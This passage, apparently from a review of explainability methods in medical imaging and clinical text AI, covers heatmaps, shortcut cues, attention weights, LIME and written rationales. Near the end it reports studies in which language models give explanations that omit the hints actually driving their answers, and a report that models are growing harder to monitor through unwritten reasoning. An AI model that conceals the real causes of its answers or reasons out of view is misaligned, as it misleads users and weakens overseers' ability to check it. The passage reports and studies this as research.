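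Such a fall can happen because the model was not trained on X-rays with black squares on them. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured this problem on 116 breast MRI scans, using a model built on DINOv3, a large pretrained vision transformer. The model classified each scan as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. The researchers removed 5% of the image at a time, either painting over it or leaving it out of the transformer's calculations. The figures below are the model's average confidence over the whole removal process, so a lower figure means a more faithful map.

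| Order of removal | Painted black | Painted white | Painted in the scan's darkest value | Excluded from the calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

When the removed patches are painted black, all the methods look about as good as random removal, and HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, looks slightly worse. The model's confidence stays near one third, the average expected over three diagnoses from a model with no information. The paint apparently disrupts the model so much that the order of removal hardly matters. Excluding the patches separates the methods clearly, and Poolpol and colleagues consider it the soundest option, but it works only for transformers. For other networks, a team could try several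 kinds of replacement and distrust any ranking that holds for only one.

Again, a heatmap's appearance did not reliably show how faithful it was. For the malignant scan that Poolpol and colleagues show, all the methods that explain a specific diagnosis marked the lesion, and Grad-CAM's map was the most diffuse. Yet Grad-CAM was one of the two most faithful methods. The model was right only 57% of the time, so the ranking may not hold for more accurate models. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, published in 2024, reported nearly the reverse for brain tumours. In its test of how much useful information the highlighted regions retained, XRAI and another method did well and Grad-CAM scored near zero.

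Heatmaps from vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in words, have so far done worse in tests than heatmaps from ordinary classifiers. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tested heatmaps in three ways. The first test checked whether a map overlapped more with the expert's box than with boxes that had been shifted, moved far away or resized. This catches maps that are just bright in the middle. The second used radiologists' outlines, and the third covered 256 patches of the image one at a time to see which affected the answer. Every medical vision-language model failed at least one test, while the classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed all three.

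### A map shows where, but not what

Even if the X-ray model's heatmap passes all of these tests, the "interpretability gap" that Ghassemi and her co-authors described remains. The edge of a collapsed lung, the tip of a chest drain and a skin fold can all lie inside one heatmap cell 5 cm wide. A finer map would narrow the candidates but still wouldn't show which feature mattered or how the model used it. To find out, a developer has to change one feature while leaving the rest of the region unchanged, for instance by erasing only the drain.

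A wrong prediction can also produce a perfectly convincing map. Networks such as DenseNet-121 average each pattern over all the cells and add up the averages with fixed weights:

S = b + Σₖ wₖ × (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aᵏᵢⱼ

The gradient of S for pattern k is wₖ/Z in every cell, so Grad-CAM's weight αₖ is also wₖ/Z. Before ReLU removes the negative values, the whole map sums to S − b, the score minus a constant. Chapagai and colleagues point out that the map is therefore only a rearrangement of the score and can't serve as independent evidence for it. If a skin fold produces a score of 91%, the map must be hot somewhere, and it will probably be hot over the fold.

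They then tested whether heatmaps help identify wrong predictions at a new hospital. They trained both networks on X-rays from one American hospital and applied them at that hospital, at Stanford and in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings that the models flagged were false alarms. They measured a heatmap's plausibility by dividing the share of its heat inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest covers. If the chest covers half the image and contains 80% of the heat, the result is 1.6.

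At the first hospital, this measure separated DenseNet-121's correct flags from its false alarms no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.48). The model's confidence, measured as the distance between its score and the decision threshold, did better (0.65). In Hanoi, 56.6% of DenseNet-121's flags were false alarms. Keeping only the more confident half of the flags reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most plausible maps reduced it to 50.3%. Adding the maps to a warning system that already used confidence improved it trivially at best. It made the system worse for DenseNet-121 in Hanoi, because more concentrated maps accompanied slightly more errors at the first hospital but fewer errors in Hanoi.

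Checking whether a heatmap highlights areas inside the chest is a crude test, and a radiologist might notice problems that it misses. But developers who ask clinicians to judge heatmaps often show them only those from correct predictions. Clinicians rated 100 heatmaps from *PulmoX-Net*, a 2026 chest X-ray model, at an average of 4.39 out of 5 for plausibility. All 100 came from correct predictions, so we can't tell from the rating whether heatmaps for wrong predictions would have looked less plausible.

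To flag doubtful predictions, a hospital should try the model's confidence first, after checking the decision threshold on its own patients. At Stanford, DenseNet-121 still ranked patients with fluid in the lungs well above those without it, but with the original threshold it detected under 1% of the patients who had fluid.

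## Finding out whether a model relies on the wrong cues

A model that relies on a shortcut, as the X-ray model did with chest drains, can still make confident predictions. People often recommend using explanations to find shortcuts, and *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* advises radiologists to treat a heatmap over the wrong part of an image as a warning sign, even when the prediction is right. Two well-known studies support this advice, although heatmaps were only part of the evidence in both.

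### Marks that identify the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The network had an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana, which had contributed no training data.

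The 0.931 overstated the network's performance even at the two original institutions. When the team tested them separately, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. At Mount Sinai 34.2% of X-rays were positive for pneumonia, against 1.2% at NIH, so in the pooled data a patient with pneumonia and one without it often came from different institutions, which made them easier to rank. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the image, scores 0.861.

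A network can use this rule only if it can recognise the hospital. Zech and colleagues trained a second network to do that, and it identified the source of more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each of the two institutions. Its heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the film to mark left or right. But the network could also recognise the hospital from other parts of the film. On average, about 36 of the 49 regions in each map were each enough to identify an NIH film with at least 95% certainty.

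These maps came from the hospital detector, so they show that hospital marks were available, not that the pneumonia network used them. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the team varied how common pneumonia was at each institution. When the rate was 5% at both, the network scored 0.739 on new images from the two institutions and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 and 0.641. (Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are imprecise.)

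Another network could distinguish Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency ones without error. The team found out why by looking through the images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency films with black and white reversed.

### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, many developers took all their COVID-19-positive X-rays from one collection and all their negative ones from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a dataset from 408 positive images, collected from scientific papers and websites, and 112,120 negative images from NIH. They assembled a second dataset from a single region of Spain, expecting it to contain fewer shortcuts.

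*Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) reports that two models trained on different datasets did much worse when each was tested on the other's data. The AUROC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 for one model and from 0.995 to 0.70 for the other. Since guessing scores 0.5, the first model lost about half of its advantage over chance and the second lost about 60%. Nine other network designs showed a similar gap.

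The saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also left-right markers, image corners, the diaphragm and the shoulders. DeGrave and colleagues then trained generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The networks changed how cloudy the lungs looked, as real disease would, but they also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the image borders. The COVID-19 models reliably switched their predictions on the altered images.

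Finally, the researchers edited images by hand. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 about a million-fold for the negative one and lowered them about 280-fold for the positive one. Almost none of 1,000 random patches of the same size had as large an effect. In another image, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to be in the positive images, raised the odds about 700-fold.

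The heatmaps succeeded here because they pointed to the shoulders, which were not an obvious place to look. But the researchers already had reason to suspect the data, and they checked what the maps suggested. Developers of earlier COVID-19 models had also published maps, usually one to three per paper, which DeGrave considers too few to reveal such errors.

### When nobody suspects the cue

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested explanations on shortcuts they had planted. Their models estimated a child's stage of bone development from hand X-rays and graded arthritis from knee X-rays. In one version of the hand data, every X-ray from the pre-puberty group carried a hospital tag. Other versions had a striped pattern or a blurred background instead.

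The researchers first confirmed that the biased models used the planted cue. They took images that a model had assigned to other groups, added the cue, and counted how often the prediction switched to the cue's group. This happened more than 85% of the time in the biased models and less than 10% of the time in normal models.

They then measured the structural similarity (1 for identical images) between each heatmap and an ideal map that marked only the cue. The table shows the results for hand X-rays.

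| Method | Tag, model uses it | Tag, model ignores it | Blur, model uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

All four methods marked the tag when the model used it, but they also marked it fairly strongly when the model ignored it. A highlighted tag is therefore a good reason to test whether the model relies on the tag, but it isn't proof. None of the methods marked the blur well, and the knee X-rays gave similar results.

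A developer who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without one. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that on such images the maps didn't reliably show that the model relied on the tag. For three of the four methods, the biased model's maps did look rather different from the normal model's, with similarities of 0.35 to 0.39. But retraining alone can change heatmaps that much, and a developer rarely has an unbiased model for comparison.

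They also tested concept activation, which measures how sensitive a prediction is to a concept that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes, with fewer false alarms than the heatmaps, but only when the user tested for them. The scores for ordinary concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, didn't reveal that anything was wrong. Concept activation detected the blur poorly even when the user tested for it.

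In another experiment, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a model for use. People not warned about shortcuts gave a biased model a median rating of 4 without an explanation and 3 with one, so explanations made them more doubtful, but not enough to reject it. Among those who were warned, only the group using concept activation rejected the model, with a median rating of 2. The model classified dog breeds, so clinicians looking at scans might respond differently.

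*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task and argues that some may detect cues that nobody suspected. Someone would still have to recognise what the explanation shows.

### Cues without a location

A hospital tag has an outline, so a map can highlight it, but exposure, sharpness and the patient's age can affect the whole image. If a model uses the brightness of the lungs to recognise a scanner, its heatmap will cover the lungs, where a radiologist hopes to see it. A map that highlights a visible marker can therefore strengthen the suspicion that a model relies on the wrong cues, but a map confined to the lungs can't rule it out.

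Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested whether models that rely less on shortcuts produce better saliency maps. They trained networks to detect pneumonia using data in which 90% of the positive X-rays came from one view, either front-to-back or back-to-front, and reversed the pattern in the test data. Ordinary training gave an AUROC of 0.20, far worse than guessing, because the networks had learned to rely on the view.

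The researchers then tried several ways of training networks to ignore everything outside the areas that experts had marked. The most successful raised the AUROC to 0.68, but the maps' overlap with the marked areas fell from 0.10 to 0.08. Another method raised the overlap to 0.17, the highest, but its AUROC was 0.49, no better than guessing.

When models detecting an enlarged heart could use the hospital as a shortcut, two methods improved both the maps and the AUROC. Maps and accuracy also improved together on artificial images where the shortcut was a small box in one corner. This fits the idea that maps are more useful for cues with a clear location. Viviano and colleagues caution that their medical datasets were small and that the training and test data differed greatly.

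### Checking the data and the subgroups

A team can test for wrong cues more directly, without a heatmap. It should first examine the data and the subgroups, then edit any suspected cue, test the model at a new hospital, and finally generate altered images for experts to review. The early steps take little effort and often suggest what to look for later.

The first step is to see how well the hospital, scanner, department and view predict the diagnosis without the image. In the pneumonia data, checking the hospital alone would have revealed the problem before anyone trained a network. Software can also look for cues that nobody recorded. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one kind of shortcut. Sharpness and contrast separated positive from negative X-rays in COVIDx, a public COVID-19 dataset, but not in three datasets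 that medical professionals had curated.

Next, the team should compare the model's performance with and without each suspected cue. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports this comparison for a pneumothorax model with an overall AUROC of 0.87. The AUROC was 0.94 for cases already treated with a chest drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The overall figure hid this gap because 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had drains. The model did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis, since an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, whereas a treated one is usually harmless.

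A radiologist discovered this by reviewing the model's mistakes and noticing that many of the missed cases had no drain. Automatic grouping can help with this kind of review. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped the pneumothorax images by the network's internal features, 17% of the images in a high-error group had drains, compared with 84% in a low-error group. The same technique found no useful groups in a set of limb X-rays.

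Many datasets don't record which images show drains. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) describes training a separate drain detector on a small labelled sample, applying it to the remaining images and keeping only those it classified with high confidence. This makes the comparison possible but leaves out images with faint or partly hidden drains.

A performance gap between subgroups doesn't prove that the model uses a shortcut. In the same study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, a hip-fracture model detected 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which are harder for anyone to see. Pneumothoraces with drains may likewise be larger or have more accurate labels.

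A shortcut can also look like a different problem. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) examined pneumothorax models that performed differently for men and women. Chest drains were more common in one sex than the other, and when the researchers balanced their frequency, the difference in performance was no longer statistically significant. A team that compared only men and women would have found the gap but could easily have missed its cause.

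Newer models need the same checks. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that models with good average results can still perform very poorly on particular findings. The researchers sampled the same combination of findings and labels for every demographic group so that differences in case mix would not be mistaken for bias.

### Editing the suspected cue

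Editing images shows whether a cue changes the model's output. To test the X-ray model, the team should erase the chest drain from many images and, as in the removal test for heatmaps, erase areas of the same size elsewhere for comparison. It should also add drains to X-rays that have none and count how often the prediction switches to pneumothorax, as Adebayo and colleagues did with their tags.

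Editing doesn't always require software. DeGrave describes how researchers applied violet surgical ink to patients' skin and found that it changed a commercial skin-cancer detector's outputs. Changing the contrast or sharpness of a whole X-ray is just as simple, so this test can detect some of the cues that heatmaps miss. It can't easily show whether a model relies on age, because age changes bones, lungs and heart together, and it can't detect cues that nobody has thought to edit.

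### New hospitals and generated images

Testing a model at a new hospital can reveal a shortcut that nobody has identified, but only if the shortcut doesn't also work there. Doctors everywhere treat pneumothorax with drains, so a model that detects drains may do well at every hospital. The test set should therefore include enough untreated patients to report the model's results for them separately.

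The COVID-19 models had a similar problem. DeGrave and colleagues found differences in patient positioning in both of their datasets, so shortcuts may also have contributed to the models' scores of 0.76 and 0.70. They conclude that external testing isn't enough and that explainable AI should be required before clinical use. Their evidence supports requiring edited and generated images more strongly than it supports requiring heatmaps alone.

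Generated images are most useful when a model's performance drops and nobody knows why. A generative model produces versions of an image that raise or lower the prediction, and experts describe what has changed. Unlike a heatmap, these images can show a change in colour, texture or brightness, and nobody has to name the cue beforehand. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used this approach with physicians to audit dermatology systems. The systems relied partly on features that dermatologists use, but often also on irrelevant ones, including artefacts of how the photograph was taken.

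The method takes expert time and a lot of computing. Each generative network in the COVID-19 study took about a week to train on one graphics processor. The generator may also change several features at once, or change something that distinguishes the two groups of images but that the model ignores. The team should therefore separately edit each feature the experts name and check whether the prediction changes.

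## Attention, highlighted words and written explanations

To test whether a model that reads clinical notes relies on a particular phrase, a developer can delete the phrase and run the model again. This is much easier than erasing a chest drain from an X-ray. Clinicians rarely see the results of such tests. They see highlighted words and sometimes a written explanation. The highlights often come from the model's attention weights, which seem to show which words the model relied on most.

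### What an attention weight measures

A language model converts each word, or fragment of a word, into a vector (a list of numbers). Attention is a way of mixing these vectors. The model calculates a weight for every word, makes the weights add up to 1, and sums the weighted vectors:

y = Σⱼ αⱼ f(xⱼ)

Here xⱼ is the vector for word j, αⱼ is its attention weight, f is a transformation the model learned in training, and y is the mixture that goes on to the next stage. A transformer does this in each of its layers, with several sets of weights (called heads) per layer.

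An attention map shows each word's weight, α, but not the transformed vector, f(x), that the weight multiplies. Suppose the notes model gives a weight of 0.8 to "discharged" and 0.2 to "alone". If the transformed vector for "discharged" has a length of 0.1 and the one for "alone" has a length of 2, then "discharged" adds 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 to the mixture and "alone" adds 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The map would highlight "discharged" even though "alone" adds five times as much.

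In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) found this pattern when they ran BERT, a widely used transformer, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT gives very large weights to punctuation and to the marker that separates two passages, although changing the marker's weights made no difference to the predictions. This seems to be because the vectors for these items are short, which cancels out the large weights. For the marker, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69. BERT also reduces the influence of common words by giving them short vectors rather than low weights, so a map of the weights wouldn't show this.

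Multiplying the weight by the vector's length is an improvement, but it still doesn't measure the word's contribution to the prediction. Two long vectors can point in opposite directions and cancel, and later layers can discard information from earlier ones. After the first layer, each vector also combines information from several words, so the vector for "appointments" includes information from "missed" and "two", and perhaps from another paragraph.

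### The dispute over attention

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights identify the words responsible for a prediction. Most of their experiments used a recurrent network, an older design that reads text word by word, with one layer of attention on top. Two of their tasks used discharge summaries from intensive care, one to recognise whether a patient had a diagnosis code for diabetes and the other to tell chronic from acute anaemia.

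They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the change in prediction when they left the word out. On the discharge summaries, the rank correlations were between 0.38 and 0.47, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. When they replaced the recurrent network with a much simpler one that processes each word separately, the correlation with the gradient rose to 0.68 for diabetes and 0.81 for anaemia. This fits the idea that attention becomes misleading once the network has mixed the words' vectors.

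Next they shuffled the weights among the words, and found many cases where the prediction hardly changed even though the original weights had been concentrated on a few words. Finally, they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. For one negative film review, the original map emphasised "waste" and the alternative emphasised "was", and the model's output was 0.01 with both. They often found such alternatives. The main exception was patients whom the model classified as diabetic, where moving the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words, such as the name of the disease, determine it.

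Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative weights. A trained model computes its weights with the same parameters every time, but Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, so there might be no actual model that would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

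They ran four tests of their own:

- They fixed all the weights to be equal. On two sets of news articles this made almost no difference, so attention couldn't have explained much there. For diabetes, the F1 score (which combines the share of flagged cases that are right with the share of true cases found) fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- They retrained the model with eight different random starts. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied a lot from one start to the next, which makes the alternatives that Jain and Wallace found look less remarkable.
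- They gave the attention weights to a simpler model that sees each word on its own, and measured how much the weights helped it.
- They trained whole models to make the same predictions as the original with different attention weights.

For both diabetes and anaemia, the last test produced models that were as accurate as the original and almost always made the same predictions, but had very different attention maps. The third test still gave a reason to prefer the original maps. The table shows the simple model's F1 scores.

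| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| Original attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Model trained to have different attention | 0.503 | 0.932 |

The original weights helped most for diabetes, so they do contain real information about which words matter. (The anaemia result is an outlier. Wiegreffe and Pinter think that a few telltale words made the original weights hard to replace, so the rival model's weights stayed closer to them.)

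But the third test shows that the weights are useful for the task, not that the highlighted words produced this patient's prediction, which is what a clinician reading a highlighted note wants to know. On that question, the two papers are closer than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that their results should caution anyone who wants one true account of the model from its attention weights, and they defend attention mainly as a source of plausible explanations.

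*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone would use attention for this purpose when other methods, such as gradients and integrated gradients, were designed to score the inputs. Those methods have the problems already described for tables and images, but they take account of the whole path from the input to the prediction.

### Attention in models of health records

Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, designed a model that avoids some of these difficulties. It predicts heart failure from the codes recorded at a patient's past visits. Each code keeps its own fixed vector, and the complicated parts of the network do nothing except calculate the weights. This lets the software compute a contribution for every code k at every visit j:

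contribution = αⱼ W(βⱼ ⊙ vₖ) xⱼₖ

Here αⱼ is the weight of the visit, βⱼ is a set of weights for each entry of the vectors at that visit, vₖ is the code's vector, W converts the result into a risk score, and xⱼₖ is 1 if the code is present. ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The attention weight αⱼ is only one factor, and Choi and colleagues say that on its own it shows which visit was influential but not why.

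RETAIN was as accurate as an ordinary recurrent network in a study of 3,884 heart failure patients and 28,903 controls. Both had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.79 for logistic regression. The evidence that RETAIN's explanations were sensible came from a single patient, whose old skin problems contributed little to its prediction and whose recent heart problems contributed a lot.

The formula treats the weights as fixed, although they depend on the codes. Suppose a visit with a weight of 0.6 includes valve disease and an irregular heartbeat, each contributing 0.3 to the risk score. Deleting the irregular heartbeat removes its 0.3, but if the visit's weight also drops to 0.4, valve disease contributes only 0.2 and the visit's total falls by 0.4. The other visits' weights would then rise. The contributions add up correctly for the patient as recorded, but they don't predict how the model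 would score a different record.

Choi and colleagues also added two heart drugs to this patient's record, and the predicted risk fell from 24.7% to 21.7%. They took this to suggest that proper medication can lower the risk of heart failure. It may well do so, but a change in the model's output is not evidence that it does.

Attention is more commonly used to assign diagnosis codes to discharge summaries for billing and records. Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, built a network that uses a separate set of attention weights to pick out the relevant passages for each code. On average, 71% of its eight most confident codes per summary were correct, and a physician judged the highlighted passages to be meaningful explanations. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) applies the dispute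 over attention to a version of this network and points out that the physician's judgment is evidence only that the explanations are plausible.

Later results are less favourable even on plausibility. In *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) had medical professionals mark the evidence for each code in 150 discharge summaries. They compared these marks with the 200 words or word fragments that got the most attention in each of three coding networks. The F1 scores for the overlap were between 6.5% and 8.8%. The test was harsh, because the professionals marked only about 13 words or fragments per code, so highlighting 200 could hardly score above 12%. But when Li and colleagues highlighted only 50 words or fragments, one of the networks still reached just 12.2% on the 50 most common codes, where a perfect selection would have scored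 far higher.

The same highlights did better on faithfulness. When Li and colleagues gave the best network only its 200 most-attended words, between 11% and 16% of the text, its precision fell by 10% on the common codes and by 25% on the full set. Those words were therefore enough for most of its predictions. Removing them hurt this network less than another one, apparently because it could recover much of the information from the remaining text. Discharge summaries repeat information, so a word can be sufficient for a prediction without being necessary.

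Highlights can also be hard to read. Transformers split unusual words into fragments, and a highlighted fragment may make no sense on its own. Software should extend each highlight to the whole word.

### Vision transformers and mixed data

A vision transformer treats the patches of a scan much as a language model treats words. It makes its prediction from a summary position, and an attention map usually shows how much weight that position gives to each patch. These maps were more repeatable than Grad-CAM in the pneumothorax study described earlier, but the objection about vector length also applies to patches.

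Attention scores can be given labels that overstate what they measure, as in a recent fertility model. In *T-MoXAI*, Inha, Vali and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on ultrasound images and clinical measurements from up to eight visits per patient to predict whether an embryo transfer would succeed. They explain its predictions with Shapley values for the visits, attention for "modality importance" (whether the ultrasound or the clinical data mattered more at a visit), and heatmaps or integrated gradients for the details. The attention score is an average over four layers with eight heads each. By the later layers, the position that started as the ultrasound image may contain a good deal of clinical data, so a high score for that position doesn't mean that the image mattered.

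During training, Inha and colleagues also rewarded the model for spreading its attention widely. The balance between ultrasound and clinical data on the chart could therefore partly reflect that reward. To test faithfulness for the visits, they hid the three most important ones, which lowered the AUROC by 0.042. Hiding three random visits lowered it by 0.027. They did not test the attention scores this way. The model was weak, with an AUROC of 0.66.

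### Weighting attention by its effect

One way to improve on raw attention is to multiply each weight by its gradient, which measures how much the prediction would change if that weight changed. A large weight then gets a low score if changing it would barely affect the prediction. Fan and colleagues included this method, known as Chefer after its first author, in the comparison on hospital records in which LIME did badly. Only two of their three types of model had attention, so they could test the method on six combinations of model and task.

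Gradient-weighted attention was more faithful than random choice in all six combinations, than LIME and KernelSHAP in five, and than integrated gradients in four. It was also about 15 times faster than integrated gradients. It did poorly in only one combination, a transformer that predicted length of stay with 24% accuracy, compared with about 58% for the other models. Fan and colleagues did not test raw attention weights, so their result does not show that the usual attention maps are faithful.

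One paper suggests adding an attention layer to recurrent models to make them easier to explain. In its tests, this lowered the AUROC by about 0.015 both for predicting death and for predicting diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The paper treats this drop as harmless, but a hospital might disagree.

Transformers also make it harder to test a word's importance by deleting it, because the rest of the network can compensate. Suppose a summary mentions heart failure twice, and each mention has an attention weight of 0.45, with 0.10 left for everything else. If a developer deletes one mention, the weights must still add up to 1, so the other mention's weight rises to 0.45/0.55, or 0.82. Heart failure's total weight falls only from 0.90 to 0.82, so the attention output barely changes. The same happens if she deletes only the other mention. Each mention looks unimportant,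 and she would have to delete both at once to test whether heart failure matters.

Researchers call this self-repair. DeepLIFT, a method that compares the network's internal signals with reference values layer by layer, did worse than random choice in three of nine combinations, all with attention-based models. Fan and colleagues suspect that self-repair is the reason, but they didn't measure it directly. GIM, a newer method designed to correct for self-repair, still did worse than random choice in two of nine combinations. Fan and colleagues think GIM may only help with much larger transformers.

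### LIME on discharge summaries

A team can also explain a text model with LIME, which deletes random words and records how the prediction changes. In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025) tried this with 467 discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones. They trained a transformer called ModernBERT to predict whether each patient's stay was longer than the median, and ran three demonstrations. They also discuss SHAP but tested only LIME.

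In the first demonstration, they took LIME's ten most important words for each of 20 patients and deleted them one at a time. The first one or two deletions usually cut the model's confidence sharply, but deletions after the third or fourth had little further effect. Deleting random words lowered confidence less and more gradually. LIME had therefore found words that mattered, but most of the words on its list mattered little. Showing only the top three would have been more accurate than showing all ten.

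They then pooled the 200 words from these lists. The most frequent included underscores, numbers and words such as "no", "and" and "Your". After they filtered out the trivial ones, terms like "pain", "blood" and "cystoscopy" ranked highest. Filtering makes the list look much better, but it doesn't change what the model responds to. If the model did respond to underscores, the unfiltered list was the faithful one and a developer needed to see it. Removing "no" is also risky in medicine, where "no fever" and "fever" are opposites. Scoring whole phrases, such as "chronic kidney disease", would solve more of the problem than deleting short words.

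For the third demonstration, Miok and colleagues wrote an artificial note about a 65-year-old woman with diabetes, kidney disease and chest pain, and used LIME to make 500 altered copies. The model gave 86 of these (17.2%) a probability above 0.75 of a long stay. One copy with a probability of 0.778 ended "presented with pain. Vitals. Labs: CK-. : for nitroglycerin." LIME fits its explanation to the model's predictions for copies like this one, which no doctor would write.

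LIME and SHAP have the same weakness with impossible combinations of lab values, but this demonstration is less alarming than it looks. The copy still contained an age, a chronic disease, pain and a heart drug, and a human reader might also guess a long stay from those. The model was also trained only on data from patients with kidney stones, so a note about chest pain was unlike its training data even before LIME broke it up.

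Miok and colleagues also list instability among LIME's problems, but they didn't measure it by rerunning LIME on the same summary. The overlap test described for tabular data works just as well on lists of words. LIME is likely to need far more copies for a thousand-word discharge summary than for a table with 20 columns.

### Two kinds of written reason

When a tool only highlights words, the reader has to work out why a phrase mattered. A written rationale states the reason, so it is easier to read but can be wrong in more ways. Which model wrote the rationale also matters a great deal.

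Some language models explain their own answers. An explanation written after the answer can't have influenced that answer, and the model may just generate the kind of justification that usually follows such an answer. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the reasoning can affect the answer, because each later word depends on the earlier ones. But it may not, because the network may already have computed an answer before writing any reasoning.

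In other products, a separate language model explains the prediction. The notes model's sentence about poor social support comes from a language model used this way. The language model receives the discharge summary, the 34% figure and possibly a list of highlighted words, but it has no access to the internal workings of the model that produced the figure. With the highlighted words, it can at best write a sentence that is as faithful as they are. Without them, it can only give reasons why a patient like this might be readmitted.

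Li and colleagues asked several language models to find the evidence for codes in the discharge summaries. Gemini 2 Flash, with an F1 of 37.3%, matched the professionals' marks far better than the coding networks' own attention did. But Gemini hadn't assigned the codes. Its highlights show what a human coder might cite, and Li and colleagues tested them only for plausibility. If a hospital displayed these highlights next to the coding network's output, they would be more convincing than the network's own attention but would give the hospital less information about the network.

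To test whether a written explanation has anything to do with the prediction, the team can give the language model the same discharge summary with a false prediction, such as 5% instead of 34%. If the model writes an equally fluent sentence about good family support and stable heart failure, it will justify whatever number it receives. The test resembles randomising a network's weights to see whether the heatmap changes, except that here a change in the explanation is the bad sign.

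### Reasons that models leave out

Researchers usually test whether a language model's explanation of its own answer is faithful by adding something to the question that should be irrelevant. If the answer changes and the explanation doesn't mention the addition, the explanation has left out a cause of the answer.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave two models worked examples in which the correct option was always "(A)". The models then tended to choose "(A)" for new questions, and their accuracy on a set of reasoning tasks fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern and instead gave other reasons for the wrong option.

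Those models produced reasoning only when a prompt asked for it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, applied the same idea to models trained to reason at length before answering. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was C. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products, but the test is easy to repeat on any of them.

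Clinical notes often contain such hints. A referral letter may say "probably a pulmonary embolism", and a language model that reads it may give the same diagnosis and justify it with the patient's heart rate and oxygen level. The doctor would take this for an independent second opinion, even though it was partly based on the diagnosis suggested in the letter.

Tests on medical questions have also found the opposite fault, where an explanation cites something that had no influence on the answer. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) changed one piece of information at a time in medical exam questions and compared the effect on the model's answer with the effect its explanation implied. Some explanations misrepresented which evidence had influenced the answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, mentioned at the start, reports the same fault in clinical language models.

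Visible reasoning may become less informative as models improve. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, concludes that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that the institute found GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing down any steps, maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. For the best earlier model, the figure was about six minutes.

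### Changing the cited facts

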